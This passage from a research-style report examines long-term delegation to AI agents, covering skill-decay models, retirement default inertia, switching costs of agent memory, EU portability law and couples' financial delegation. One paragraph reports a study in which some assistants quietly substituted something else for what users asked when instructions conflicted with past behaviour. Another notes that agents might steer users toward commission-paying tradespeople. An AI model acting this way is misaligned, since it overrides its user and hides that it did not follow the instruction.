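For the Polish endoscopists, a 21% decline over 12 weeks gives a rate of 0.02 per week. But the formula gives a rate for any decline, so fitting it to one observation can't test the model, as Park and colleagues acknowledge. A straight line without a threshold would fit this decline equally well. The formula also leaves out relearning, so the estimates don't help show whether people could take tasks back.

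Some of the declines are doubtful too. The endoscopists' detection rate may have fallen for reasons other than AI. For satellite navigation, Park and colleagues turned a correlation of −0.68 between use and spatial memory into a 30% loss of ability, but a correlation only shows how closely two things vary together, so it can't give the size of a loss. They also counted a 38% failure rate among airline pilots as a 38% loss of skill.

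Their main test uses mathematics scores from PISA, an international survey of 15-year-olds. They fitted the first equation to 102 scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for the share that people delegate. The model accounted for 94.6% of the variation with only three adjustable numbers.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because much of the variation is between countries. Finland's pupils scored far above Indonesia's in 2003, although more Finns were online. The model can match this only if it starts each country at a different level. Park and colleagues apparently took those starting levels from the data without counting them among the three numbers. Yet they counted a separate level for each country in one of the rival models.

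Internet adoption is also a poor measure of delegation. Pupils use the internet for many things besides getting answers to mathematics problems, and almost all of these scores date from before chatbots were widely available. Adoption rose in every country, so anything else that changed steadily over those two decades might fit the decline about as well. Park and colleagues mention curriculum reforms, demographic change and the pandemic, and accept that they can't show what caused the decline.

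The scores also show no threshold. The average across OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies, fell gradually from 500 to 472 over 19 years. Park and colleagues describe the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model.

A proper test would follow the same people over time. Huang and Vishnoi suggest recording how many tasks each person delegates and regularly giving them randomly chosen tasks to do without AI. Researchers could then estimate the boundary and check whether people on either side of it drift apart. So far, Huang and Vishnoi have demonstrated the method only on invented data. If early reliance made no difference to later skill among people who started equally skilled, that would count against their model.

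## Defaults and inertia in retirement saving

The translator in Huang and Vishnoi's model keeps comparing her work with the AI's and adjusts how much she delegates. The fourth premise of the ratchet argument is that real people seldom do this, because nothing regularly prompts them to review a decision they have handed over. Retirement saving is the best-measured test of that premise, because pension firms hold years of records on what millions of savers changed and left alone.

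### Arrangements that run by themselves

Many American employers offer a 401(k), a retirement account into which employees pay part of their wages. Employers often match these contributions. Under the older opt-in system, an employee saves nothing until she signs up. Under automatic enrolment, the employer signs her up at a preset rate, usually 3% to 6% of pay, and puts the money into a preset fund unless she objects. Some employers add automatic escalation, which raises her rate every year, usually by 1% of pay, up to a ceiling.

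The default fund is now usually a target-date fund, named after the year the saver expects to retire. Its managers hold mostly shares while the saver is young and move the money into bonds as that year approaches.

A preset contribution rate is only a default, the rate that applies if an employee does nothing. Her employer chose 3% once, and nobody decides each year whether it still suits her. A target-date fund is full delegation, because its managers keep choosing the mix of shares and bonds for decades. She takes that decision back if she starts choosing the mix herself.

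### How long people stay

*For Better or for Worse* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2001) studied three large firms that had introduced automatic enrolment. At first, about 80% of participants kept both the default contribution rate of 2% or 3% and the very low-risk default fund. After three years, half still had both.

That alone doesn't prove inertia, which means staying with an arrangement when another would suit better. Perhaps 3% suited half of them. *Influencing Retirement Savings Decisions with Automatic Enrollment and Related Tools* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2024) describes a better test, at a company that raised its default from 3% to 6%. Among employees hired under the 3% default, 28% were saving 3% and 24% were saving 6% between 15 and 24 months later. Among those hired under the 6% default, 4% were saving 3% and 49% were saving 6%. The second group is unlikely to have simply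 wanted to save so much more. Many people in one or both groups must have been saving at their rate because their employer had set it.

Randomized experiments show the same influence. In *Automating Short-Term Payroll Savings* (2024), Berk, Choi and colleagues tested ways of enrolling 7,404 British employees in a short-term savings account. After nine months, participation was 48 percentage points higher among those whose employer had enrolled them automatically than among those who had to sign up.

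How long defaults last varies widely. In earlier research reviewed by Beshears, Guo and colleagues in *Automatic enrollment with a 12 percent default contribution rate*, between 22% and 72% of employees were still at the default rate at various points in their first five years. In *When Nudges Are Forever*, Cronqvist, Thaler and Yu (2018) examined the choices of all 7.3 million savers in Sweden's national pension plan from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that the effects of the original nudges had lasted nearly two decades. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Policy Makers Should Nudge More*, they warn against generalising from this result and suggest that a menu of almost 900 funds may have made the default more attractive.

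The most recent American figures come from Vanguard's *How America Saves* (2026), which covers 4.6 million accounts. The share of participants with all their money in a single target-date fund rose from 2% in 2005 to 61% in 2025, and only 1% of these participants traded in 2025. Among all participants without an adviser, 5% traded that year, compared with 20% in 2004.

Those figures exaggerate the inertia somewhat. Savers who pick their own funds have to trade now and then to keep the mix they want, while the managers of a target-date fund do this for its holders. Savers who moved all their money out of such a fund may also no longer be counted among its holders. Still, if large numbers were leaving to manage their own investments, the share in target-date funds would probably not have kept growing.

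Robo-advisers, programs that choose and adjust a portfolio for each client, would be a closer parallel to AI agents. The nearest thing in Vanguard's records is the managed account, in which an advisory service chooses the funds and does the trading. About 7% of participants have had one each year since 2021. Nearly all of these accounts had trades in 2025, but the adviser makes the trades, so they don't show whether clients ever reconsider. The steady 7% doesn't show this either, because the same clients could be staying or as many could be leaving as joining.

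### Five reasons for staying put

People might stay with a default because switching takes effort, because they keep putting it off, because they read the default as advice, because they haven't noticed it, or because they like it. These explanations differ in what would lead people to take the decision back. If effort is the obstacle, more people should switch once switching gets easier. Procrastinators should respond to a deadline, and people who haven't noticed the default should respond to a reminder. People who read the default as expert advice should stop favoring it once they learn that someone picked it at random. Satisfied people should stay despite any of these changes, until the default stops suiting them.

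Blumenstock, Callen and Ghani (2018), in *Why Do Defaults Affect Behavior*, tested most of these predictions at Roshan, an Afghan telephone company. They randomly assigned 949 employees a starting savings rate of either 0% or 5% of salary, and separately assigned some of them a matching contribution. Two months later, participation was 40 percentage points higher among those who started at 5%. Offering a 50% match had about the same effect as starting someone at 5%.

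Advice can't explain this, because the company assigned the rates by open lottery and told everyone so. Only 6 of 472 employees actively chose the supposedly recommended 5%, and most of those who opted in chose the maximum of 10%. Paperwork can't explain much either, since employees could change their rate by telling the personnel department in person, by phone or by text.

Reminders also made little difference. Blumenstock and colleagues sent 224 employees a text message stating their current rate and the number to call to change it, and 6 of them changed it. A consultation worked better, and 54 of the 469 employees who received one changed their rate within about a day. The part of the consultation most closely linked to switching was an adviser's calculation of how much the employee would save at different rates. This suggests that the main difficulty was working out which rate to choose.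 The evidence is limited, though, because employees chose whether to ask for the calculations, and those already thinking of switching may have been more interested in seeing them. The adviser could also change the rate on the spot, which removed the opportunity to put it off.

People can put off a task even when it takes little effort. Suppose reviewing her savings would take the homeowner $100 worth of effort and be worth $120 to her later, so she should do it. But she counts anything that isn't happening today at 70% of its value. Reviewing today then seems to be worth 0.7 × 120 − 100, a loss of $16, while reviewing next week seems to be worth 0.7 × (120 − 100), a gain of $14. She plans to do it next week, and when next week comes she makes the same calculation. Even if the review took only $10 worth of effort, she would still put it off, because doing it today would seem to be worth $74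 and doing it next week $77.

Blumenstock and colleagues measured this tendency by letting employees choose between earlier and later payments. The least impatient tenth of employees were 9 percentage points less likely than the most impatient tenth to still be at the default, a real but modest difference. Beshears, Choi and colleagues found the same gap between plans and actions in a 2001 survey at an American company, where 68% of employees felt they were saving too little, 24% planned to save more soon, and 3% did.

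When Blumenstock and colleagues asked employees why they hadn't changed their contribution rate, common answers were that they couldn't afford to save, didn't want to take part, or were satisfied with it. No one mentioned their employer's opinion.

The lottery rules out advice as an explanation only for people whose fund was chosen that way. Most American employees have no reason to think their employer picked a fund at random, and many could reasonably assume that someone who knew about investing chose it. For them, staying may be a decision to trust the employer, much as the homeowner trusts an agent that knows more about insurance than she does.

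### A cost of about $250

Economists can also estimate how large an obstacle, in dollars, would produce the inertia they observe. Earlier estimates ran from $1,000 to more than $2,000 per employee, which is hard to believe when the obstacle is a phone call and a form. Choukhmane (2025), in *Default Options and Retirement Saving Dynamics*, used records from more than 100 American retirement plans and estimated it at about $250.

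The estimate is lower because Choukhmane's model allows people to catch up. Suppose an employee earns $40,000, and her employer adds 50 cents for every dollar she saves, on savings of up to 6% of her pay. If she saves 3% for two years, she puts in $2,400 and receives $1,200 from her employer. The totals are the same if she saves nothing in the first year and 6% in the second. Waiting a year has cost her little, so a small obstacle is enough to make her wait. Earlier estimates counted the first year's matching money as lost.

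Many people do catch up. Choukhmane's 2019 draft compared employees hired at 34 firms just before and just after the firms introduced automatic enrolment at 3%. After three years, the median employee in each group had contributed about the same total. Many of those who started at zero had reviewed their savings without being forced to. Among people who saved less than the median, the gap remained. Choukhmane's model predicts that automatic enrolment makes almost no difference to most people's wealth at retirement, but raises it for those with the lowest lifetime earnings, for whom $250 is a larger share of income.

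The $250 figure covers everything that makes switching unpleasant, including procrastination, so it can't show which explanation is right. The estimate also depends on the model. In *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices*, Choukhmane and de Silva (2024) estimated that changing one's savings rate feels like losing $488 and changing one's funds feels like losing $156. They caution that such costs are specific to a setting, not fixed traits of people.

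One finding helps to separate the explanations. In the 2019 draft, Choukhmane looked at 86 firms that raised a default that was already above zero. When the default rose from 3% to 6%, participation fell by about 2.5 percentage points, and the share of employees choosing to save just 1% or 2% rose by about 3 points. If the default anchored people's idea of a sensible rate, a higher default should have led them to save more. The effort of switching easily explains the fall. Someone who would like to save 1% may accept 3% to avoid that effort, but 6% is far enough from their preferred rate to make them act.

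### Does one default make people passive later?

A ratchet would also require that accepting one default makes people less likely to make an active choice about the next arrangement. Britain phased in compulsory automatic enrolment by employer size, so for some years people could move from a firm that enrolled them automatically to one that didn't. Choukhmane found that people who made this move were about 13 percentage points less likely to join the new employer's pension scheme than colleagues who had never been automatically enrolled.

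This may not be learned passivity, because these people had also built up more savings and so had less need to join. The model predicts an effect of about this size from the extra savings alone, though Choukhmane mentions that people may also have expected the new employer to enrol them. When the Afghan experiment ended, the company asked everyone to decide whether to keep saving without matching money. Participation was 25% higher among those who had originally started at 5%, so having let someone else start their savings seems to have left them more willing, not less, to save by choice.

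### How much of the effect survives

Even in retirement plans, life events interrupt inertia more often than the fourth premise suggests. *Smaller than We Thought* (Choi, Laibson and colleagues, 2024) compared employees hired in the year before and the year after nine firms introduced automatic policies. In the first year's data, automatic enrolment seemed to raise saving by 2.2% of pay. The estimate fell to 1.8% with five years of data, because employees hired before the policies were catching up. It fell to 1.5% after allowing for employees who left too early to keep all of the employer's contributions, and to 0.6%, or $240 a year for someone earning $40,000, after also allowing for those who withdrew their savings on leaving.

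Changing jobs therefore prompts savers to review their retirement saving. In Vanguard-run plans with an automatic feature, 52% of new employees had left their employer within three years. Choi and colleagues found that departing employees cashed out 42% of the money in their accounts. Not all of these withdrawals were deliberate, because employers could close accounts holding less than $1,000 and post the owner a cheque. A new employer may also enrol the saver automatically at a new default, so changing jobs does not always return the decision to her.

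Escalation prompts employees to reconsider each year, because it takes more of their pay. An early study suggested that about 85% of people accept escalation when it is the default, but most of its data ended before the first increase was due. Choi and colleagues counted the increases that actually happened. At five firms, the rate went up for 40% of employees still there on the first escalation date. In a larger group of 21 plans, the share was 43% on the first date, 36% on the second and 29% on the third.

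Other savers have been more compliant. At Vanguard, about 60% accepted the increase in each of their first three years, perhaps because they noticed the date less. In Britain, the minimum default contribution rose in stages from 2% to 8% of pay, and opting out did not rise significantly. But opting out also became more expensive, because it meant giving up an employer's contribution that had grown from 1% to 3%.

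### Whether bad defaults get abandoned

If people leave defaults that suit them badly and keep those that suit them well, there is no need to worry that they rarely take decisions back from AI agents. Beshears, Guo and colleagues studied a British firm whose default suited almost nobody. The firm enrolled new employees at a contribution rate of 12% of pay but matched only contributions between 12% and 18%, so an employee who stayed at 12% gave up a large part of her wages and earned no match. After a year, only 25% of employees were still at 12%, compared with about half in studies of lower defaults.

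In the same year, 66% of them kept the default fund. Most of these had changed their contribution rate, so roughly half of all employees had changed the rate but kept the fund. They had noticed the scheme and were able to change it, so neither inattention nor general laziness can explain why they kept the fund. Either it suited them, or they knew how much they wanted to save but not how to invest it, and so couldn't tell whether they should leave the fund.

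Low earners were slower than high earners to leave the 12% default. Employees still at 12% earned about a third less than one would expect from the pay of those who had chosen other rates. Yet low earners who did leave moved further from 12% than high earners did, which suggests that the default suited low earners worse. Beshears, Guo and colleagues conclude that low earners face higher barriers to making an active choice. The study covers one firm and has no comparison group hired without automatic enrolment, so it can't show how the same people would have saved without it.

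Choukhmane and de Silva provide a cleaner test by studying firms that changed their default fund. Some employees started in a money market fund, a very safe fund that holds no shares. Within a year, 42% had moved at least some money into shares. Others, hired just after the change, started in a target-date fund, and only 5% got rid of their shares. Switching was similarly difficult for both groups, so the difference must be largely due to how well the default suited them. Most people in target-date funds apparently keep their shares because they want them.

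Choukhmane and de Silva estimate that 94% of these savers would prefer to own some shares if switching were no trouble. If so, 94 of every 100 people in the money market fund had a reason to leave, and 42 did so within a year, which gives a rough estimate of 45%. The other 52 were still in a fund they wouldn't have chosen.

The 94% estimate depends on assumptions about people who never made an active choice. Without those assumptions, the data show only that between 42% and 95% of people prefer shares. If the true figure is 42%, everyone with a reason to leave had left. Some of the 42% may also have moved into a target-date fund, which would mean they switched delegates rather than starting to choose the mix themselves. Even so, a take-back rate of around 45% in a year would be far from rare, though it would not come close to guaranteeing that people escape bad arrangements.

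### Making people choose

An employer can also require everyone to decide instead of setting a default. *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, by Carroll, Choi and colleagues, studied a large American financial firm that did this by accident. Until November 1997, the firm gave new employees 30 days to return a form saying whether they wanted to join the 401(k). There was no penalty for ignoring the form, but only 5% did, probably because it came in a packet with other forms that the law required. The firm then switched to a telephone system, which employees called if they wanted to join.

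Three months after starting work, people who had received the form had an enrolment rate 28 percentage points higher than those who had only the telephone number. The second group took about thirty months to reach the same level. Since the form recommended nothing, the gap is good evidence of procrastination. Most of these people wanted to save and would have enrolled years later without the form.

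In Carroll and colleagues' model, requiring an active choice works best when people tend to procrastinate and have very different needs, because no single default can then suit most of them. A default works better when people know too little to choose well. Requiring a choice also takes up their time, perhaps at a bad moment.

The form solved only part of the problem because it made people decide just once, in their first month, and their choice then stayed in place until they changed it. A saver who picked 5% at 25 could still be contributing 5% at 45 without having thought about it since. To deal with the fourth premise, the employer would have to ask again every few years.

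### From a pension fund to an AI agent

A standing permission, such as letting an agent renew the home insurance every year, is like a default fund because it continues if the user does nothing. The evidence from pensions suggests that reminding the homeowner every year that she can switch it off would achieve little. Showing her what she would have paid elsewhere should work better, since she would have less to work out herself. A permission that lapsed unless she renewed it would work like the form in Carroll and colleagues' study, although she might renew it without looking, depending on how the agent asks for approval.

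The pension figures also suggest when she would stop using her agent. If its choices became $60 a year worse than her own and switching felt like losing $160, she would switch only if she expected the problem to last about three years. Switching could be much easier than that, since revoking a permission may take seconds, or much harder if she would lose what the agent has learned about her. She would also have to notice the $60 loss. The British employees who changed a bad savings rate but kept their fund suggest that people act more readily on a cost they can see in their pay.

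People could be more likely to take decisions back from an agent than to opt out of a pension default. The homeowner chose to turn on her agent, while an automatically enrolled employee may never have thought about the matter. If the agent buys groceries, she also sees its choices every week, whereas a saver may not learn for thirty years whether her fund was a good one.

Retirement saving differs most from delegation to AI agents in how delegation grows. The managers of a target-date fund make one kind of decision for forty years and never offer to take on other kinds. Pension records can therefore show that a handover lasts, but not that it leads to another. Escalation is the only one of these arrangements that repeatedly raises the saver's contribution, and in the 21 plans that Choi and colleagues examined, most employees did not go along with even the first increase. However, those employees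 were being asked for more money, while an agent that offers to take over another chore is offering to save time.

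## The agent's knowledge as a switching cost

A switching cost is what a person loses or must spend to change provider or do a task alone. When an AI agent has served for years, one such cost is replacing what it has learned, including things its principal has forgotten or never knew. A saver who leaves a target-date fund, by contrast, loses no information she will need later, because its managers know little about her beyond the year she expects to retire.

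Suppose the homeowner's agent has handled repairs to her house for five years. It picks the tradespeople, agrees terms and answers their messages. It has learned which plumber turns up on time. It accepted a clause limiting the roofer's liability because the roofer took $400 off the price, and it promised a neighbour that no builder would block the shared drive before nine. The homeowner approved some of this but has forgotten it, and she never saw the rest. A widow whose husband kept all the financial records can be in a similar position.

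### Records, summaries and habits

In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), the philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. Most people can recognise a friend's face, for example, but can't describe it well enough for a stranger to find the friend in a crowd. A delegate's tacit context is whatever it has learned about its principal that nobody has written down in usable form.

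Much of what an agent has learned is not tacit in this sense. Some of it is in stored records, such as messages, contracts and invoices, and some is in learned summaries that the software derives from those records, such as "prefers weekday appointments". The rest is habits that exist only in the agent's behaviour. For example, it may get a second quote whenever a job looks urgent, although no file contains such a rule. The habit comes from how the underlying model responds to the whole history. Even a stored record may be unusable in practice. The reason for the roofer's clause could be in one of 5,000 messages, and the homeowner would find it only if she already knew to look.

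Researchers can test how much an agent's experience depends on the model by giving one model's notes to another. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tried this in both directions with Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5. Mistral, the weaker model, solved 6.4% of tasks without notes, 17.0% with its own notes, and 28.9% with Sonnet's. Sonnet improved from 24.8% to 31.4% with Mistral's notes. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents also did better with another model's notes than with none, but they did best with their own. Good notes can therefore transfer a lot of experience between models. But these notes were about how to do tasks well, which is probably easier to put into words than one person's tastes.

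An agent's habits can also change while the user stays with the same vendor. *MIGRO* (2026), which presents a memory system that can move between models, finds that a new model interprets the same history differently. A vendor that upgrades its model may therefore change an agent's habits. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) warns that accuracy on the first day doesn't show whether stored memories will still work after the next upgrade.

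### Changing agents and taking the decision back

Someone dissatisfied with an agent can switch to another one or take the decision back, and the lost knowledge is much harder to recover in the second case. A new agent can read five years of messages in minutes. If the homeowner's agent exchanged 20 messages a week and she needed half a minute for each, reading all five years' worth would take her 43 hours. An export file may therefore solve most of the problem for someone switching agents but do little for someone taking the decision back, who still has to absorb what is in it.

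Loading a long history into a new agent also seems cheap. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) compared what two providers charged for reading the same history, at lengths of up to 200,000 tokens (each roughly the size of a short word). Providers give a discount on text they have recently processed, and a customer who leaves loses it. But without that discount, the new provider's charge was 44% to 47% lower than the old one's, so there was no price penalty for switching. The comparison covers only one pair of providers and doesn't measure how well the new model used what it read.

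*Memory Power Asymmetry in Human-AI Relationships* (2025) says that people who leave an AI system lose its tailored memory, have to teach a new system their preferences and, where the history is intimate, suffer a psychological loss. It proposes that strong portability rights would reduce these burdens. Such rights would help people change agents, but they could make people even less likely to take decisions back, because a dissatisfied homeowner who can easily hire a better agent has less reason to go back to phoning plumbers.

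### When catching up is worth it

Suppose the agent saves her 2 hours a week on repairs. If she took them back today, she would need 30 hours to catch up, plus an extra hour for each month she waits. As long as the agent handles repairs as well as she would, she has no reason to take them back, and the 30 hours don't affect her decision.

They start to matter if the agent gets worse. Once its mistakes cost her the equivalent of 4 hours a week, she would be 2 hours a week better off doing the work herself. The time she needs to recover the cost of catching up depends on when she starts:

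| When she takes repairs back | Hours of catching up | Weeks to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Now | 30 | 15 |
| In one year | 42 | 21 |
| In five years | 90 | 45 |

As taking decisions back requires more time, she also puts up with a worse agent. Taking them back now would save her time overall within a year only if the agent's mistakes take up more than 2.6 hours of her week. In five years, that threshold will be 3.7 hours.

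A deadline makes waiting even worse. If she plans to sell the house in a year, taking repairs back today saves her a net 74 hours by then. If she waits eight months, taking them back will no longer be worthwhile.

She may still have been right to delegate, since the agent has saved her about 520 hours in five years, far more than the 30 she would now need to catch up. That catch-up time may also stop growing at some point, because old knowledge goes out of date. For example, she wouldn't need to learn that a plumber was punctual if he had since retired.

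### Low prices first, higher prices later

Vendors have a commercial interest in switching costs. In their survey of switching costs, *Coordination and Lock-In*, Farrell and Klemperer (2007) explain that firms compete hard for new customers with introductory offers and low prices because they can charge more once leaving would be costly for those customers. Switching costs also discourage customers from moving when another supplier becomes more efficient.

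For example, suppose running an agent costs its provider $100 a year, and leaving would take time and trouble that the homeowner values at $60. The provider can charge her up to $160 in the second year before a rival charging $100 becomes the better deal. Because of this later profit, providers would compete for her by cutting the first year's price to as little as $40. She would then pay $200 over two years, the same as if leaving were effortless.

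So she isn't necessarily overcharged, but the agent is cheapest when she is deciding whether to delegate. The provider could also collect its $60 by spending less on the service or steering her towards tradespeople who pay commission, which she would probably take longer to notice than a higher fee.

Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss argue in *Protocols and Power* (2025) that large technology companies are now competing for the advantage that comes from an assistant's knowledge of its user. As AI models become more alike, this knowledge becomes a better way to keep customers than the model itself. But loyalty alone isn't evidence of lock-in. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) leaves open whether people who use a single assistant are stuck with it or simply think it is the best.

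### Inertia worth $2,032 a year

The best-known estimate of what people lose by not switching comes from health insurance. In *Adverse Selection and Inertia in Health Insurance Markets*, Handel (2013) studied a large firm that had changed its health plans. He compared two groups of about 1,500 employees with almost identical demographics. One group joined in the year that premiums for comprehensive insurance rose, and had to choose a plan at the new prices. The other had joined a year earlier, and many of its members would keep comprehensive insurance if they did nothing. The newcomers were much less likely to choose comprehensive insurance.

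Handel estimated that inertia cost employees an average of $2,032 a year, using a model that also accounted for health risks and risk aversion, according to LSE's *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (2014). This is about eight times Choukhmane's $250 for retirement saving, although the two figures come from different models and concern different decisions.

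Like Choukhmane's figure, the $2,032 combines effort, procrastination and inattention, so it doesn't measure how much of the problem is lost knowledge. The newcomers had to pay attention to the choice, so the gap between the groups reflects attention as well as effort. Handel's 2011 version was titled *Adverse Selection and Switching Costs in Health Insurance Markets*, but the published title replaced "switching costs" with "inertia".

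Making the homeowner choose again each year could help if she hasn't noticed that her agent has got worse. But if she no longer knows which plumber to trust, she may be unable to choose well even if she thinks carefully.

Handel also found that reducing inertia could backfire. When employees chose better plans for themselves, the generous plan was left with a larger share of people with high medical costs, and its premium rose. Once prices adjusted, this doubled the existing loss from people sorting into plans by medical cost. The result depends on the price of insurance reflecting who else buys it, so it wouldn't apply to choosing a plumber.

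### What users can take with them in late 2026

The main assistants now let people move their records fairly easily. ChatGPT and Claude users can download their conversations, and Google's *Import from other AI platforms to Gemini Apps* explains how to upload them to Gemini in files of up to 5 GB. That help page excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but Google announced the tools for British users in *Gemini launches new personalisation features in the UK*. Meta also accepts chat files, according to *How to Divorce Your Chatbot* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026).

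Moving a learned summary is cruder. Google and Anthropic both provide a prompt that users paste into their old assistant to get a list of what it has learned about them. Users then paste that list into the new assistant. In Anthropic's *Import and export your memory from Claude*, the prompt includes an instruction not to summarise or leave out any entries, but the user has to rely on the old assistant to comply. Anthropic calls these imports experimental and warns that Claude, whose memory focuses on work, may not keep unrelated personal details, which could easily include the homeowner's opinion of her plumber.

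Users can't always see everything an assistant draws on, either. Anthropic lets users view Claude's memory exactly as Claude receives it. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory summary is high-level and may omit details, and the sources listed under an answer may not include everything that influenced it. A poster on OpenAI's forum complained in *Memory Summary should not replace Saved Memories* that such summaries were replacing separate memories that users could edit and keep word for word.

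The newer kind of memory seems to work better. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, ChatGPT's score for staying accurate over time rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026. But a memory that keeps rewriting itself is harder to check and copy than a fixed list.

Other tools help people decide what to move. Selective Memory, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, runs on the user's own computer and flags sensitive conversations in files exported from ChatGPT or Claude. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) predicts that exporting data will become effortless, as syncing photos did. It also warns that people who combine all their data with one AI provider may give that provider a fuller picture of themselves than any single platform had. That would make it harder to leave the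 new provider.

### What the law requires

Article 20 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company and pass it to another company. They can also have the first company send it directly, where technically feasible. The right applies to data processed automatically on the basis of the person's consent or a contract.

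In 2017 guidelines, EU data protection authorities interpreted "provided" to include data a company observes while someone uses its service, but not what it infers from that data. The homeowner could therefore claim her messages, but probably not the agent's conclusion that she tolerates delays to save money. Article 15, which gives people access to their personal data, would let her ask to see that conclusion, but it doesn't require the company to transfer it to a rival.

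Companies commonly offer downloads but rarely direct transfers, according to the Data Transfer Initiative's *A turning point for AI portability* (2026). The Initiative, a non-profit that promotes data portability, doubts that technical difficulty is still a plausible excuse for this. It argued in *The path forward for AI personal data portability* (2025) that companies may no longer need to agree on a common format, because AI systems can read data in almost any form.

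The EU's Digital Markets Act has a stronger rule, but it applies only to gatekeepers, large companies that the European Commission designates for particular services. Article 6(9) requires gatekeepers to give users free, continuous and real-time access to the data those users provide or generate on these services. The ICLE, a law and economics research centre, points out that an AI assistant comes under the act only if it fits an existing category, such as search engines or virtual assistants. In its first review of the act, in 2026, the Commission decided not to add generative AI as a category, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*.

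The Commission did designate ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on August 31, 2026, but under a different law, the Digital Services Act. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, list the resulting duties, which include risk assessments and independent audits but not moving a user's data to another assistant.

These portability rules give the homeowner a right to files. They don't oblige anyone to help her understand five years of repairs.

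### Whether an agent can brief its principal

An agent that can run her repairs should also be able to explain them. It could write a few pages on which tradespeople to use, which promises are outstanding and why it accepted unusual terms, then answer questions as they come up. If this reduced each hour of catching up to 15 minutes, catching up today would take her 7.5 hours instead of 30. Five years from now, she would break even in about 11 weeks instead of 45.

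*Agentic Metacognition* (2025) proposes a handoff of this kind for agents that predict they are about to fail. The agent passes on the conversation, the original request, any partial results and the state of the task, along with a readable summary of what it was trying to do and why it stopped. This handoff covers a single interrupted task, but the homeowner needs an account of hundreds of finished ones, and the agent must judge what still matters.

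Summaries can lose the details that constrain a decision. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tests for this loss in handoffs between AI agents. One agent sees the full record and finds an obstacle, such as a missing approval. A second step turns this into a note, and another agent must act on the note without seeing the full rules. The homeowner would be in the same position as that last agent. If the briefing says that the neighbour "prefers" a clear drive before nine, she may break a promise without knowing that anyone made it.

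What an agent has learned about the homeowner may also get in the way when she changes her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) studied assistants whose users gave instructions that conflicted with the users' past behaviour. Some assistants objected openly, so they completed fewer tasks but followed the instruction in what they did send. Others completed the task but substituted something else for what the user had asked for. An agent that has learned that the homeowner hates dealing with builders might similarly treat her wish to resume dealing with them as a passing mood.

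A briefing is least reliable when she most needs it. If she is leaving because the agent favours tradespeople who pay commission, she can't safely rely on its list of good plumbers. If the vendor has closed down, there may be no agent left to ask. An export file is therefore more useful than it first appeared, because she could give it to an independent agent and ask for a second briefing. She would then need to read only the messages about points on which the two briefings differ.

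If she chose the plumber herself, she would have taken the decision back, but she would still depend on agents for most of the facts. As in Aghion and Tirole's model, whoever supplied those facts would keep some of the real authority. Their share should shrink as she deals with plumbers directly and learns which ones turn up.

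## Household finances and widowhood

Couples who leave their finances to one partner are a natural test of long delegation because the delegate usually means well, the arrangement can last for most of a lifetime, and it ends whether or not the other partner is ready. Unlike the homeowner, who can ask her agent for a briefing before she takes repairs back, a widow whose husband managed the couple's money for forty years has to resume managing it without his help.

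### How one partner gets the job

Couples don't seem to choose who manages their money based on who knows more about it. Ward and Lynch (2019), in *On a Need-to-Know Basis*, studied how partners divide financial responsibility and what each then learns. They found no statistical link between partners' financial knowledge and their share of the responsibility in the first five years of a relationship, according to Financial Planning's *How advisors can help couples avoid a super risky financial behavior*. In new couples, the job of managing money went to whoever "hated it the least" and was doing less of the other shared work, Ward explains in McCombs School of Business' *Is Your Partner Wrecking Your Financial Literacy?*

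Tharp, a finance professor, points out that this fits comparative advantage. An accountant who works sixty hours a week may sensibly leave the household budget to a partner who knows less about money but has free evenings.

### How knowledge drifts apart

Eisenberg reports in *Dangers Spouses Face When They're Left Out of Money Decisions* that Ward and Lynch put 13 financial questions to roughly 275 people who were married, engaged or living together. Among people who handled all the couple's finances, scores were higher in longer relationships, while among those who handled none, scores were lower in longer relationships. When partners shared the work equally, both scored slightly higher the longer they had been together.

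This suggests that people lose knowledge by delegating, but as Tharp notes, Ward and Lynch compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Someone who has left the finances to a partner for decades may never have known much about them. Couples who met in the 1970s may have given the job to whoever knew more, even if new couples today don't. The McCombs School of Business says more cautiously that partners with very little responsibility don't improve and that some may get worse.

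Ward and Lynch's experiment provides better evidence of cause. They gave people in new relationships false feedback about how much their partner knew about health and money. Those who believed their partner knew a lot about health but little about money learned and retained more new information about money, even if they felt insecure about the subject. People seem to learn less about whatever they expect someone else to handle, much as Sparrow and colleagues' participants remembered less of what they expected a computer to save.

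In the final study, partners separately made decisions such as choosing a car loan or an investment fund. Those with less financial responsibility chose worse, even when they could read expert information first. The people who had delegated the most for the longest were the least likely to read it. Ward and Lynch call this "double trouble", because someone left alone would lack knowledge and be slow to look for it. But these people still had a partner to rely on, and might have read more if they had expected to manage by themselves.

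Couples also gain from specialising. Tharp observes that people who handled everything had the highest scores, so a couple with one specialist may make better-informed decisions than a couple who share the work. The risk that the specialist dies is also small at first. For a couple who are both 25, Tharp puts the chance of dying before 50 at 3.8% for the husband and 2.3% for the wife.

### Learning before widowhood

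If the risk comes mostly later, the other partner may do best to learn later too. Hsu (2011), in *Aging and Strategic Learning*, turns this idea into a model. The husband manages the money and dies first, and the wife uses financial knowledge only after his death. If he will die in *n* years, something she learns today is worth

[β(1 − δ)]ⁿ

times what it would be worth if she learned it at the time of his death. Here β is the share of its value that a benefit keeps when it arrives a year later, and δ is the share of her unused knowledge that she forgets or that goes out of date each year.

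In one example, Hsu sets β at 0.97 and δ at 0.03. Learning something 20 years before widowhood is then worth about 30% as much as learning it at the last moment, and learning it five years before is worth 74% as much. Since learning takes time and effort whenever a wife does it, the model predicts that she will put most of it off and then speed up as widowhood approaches.

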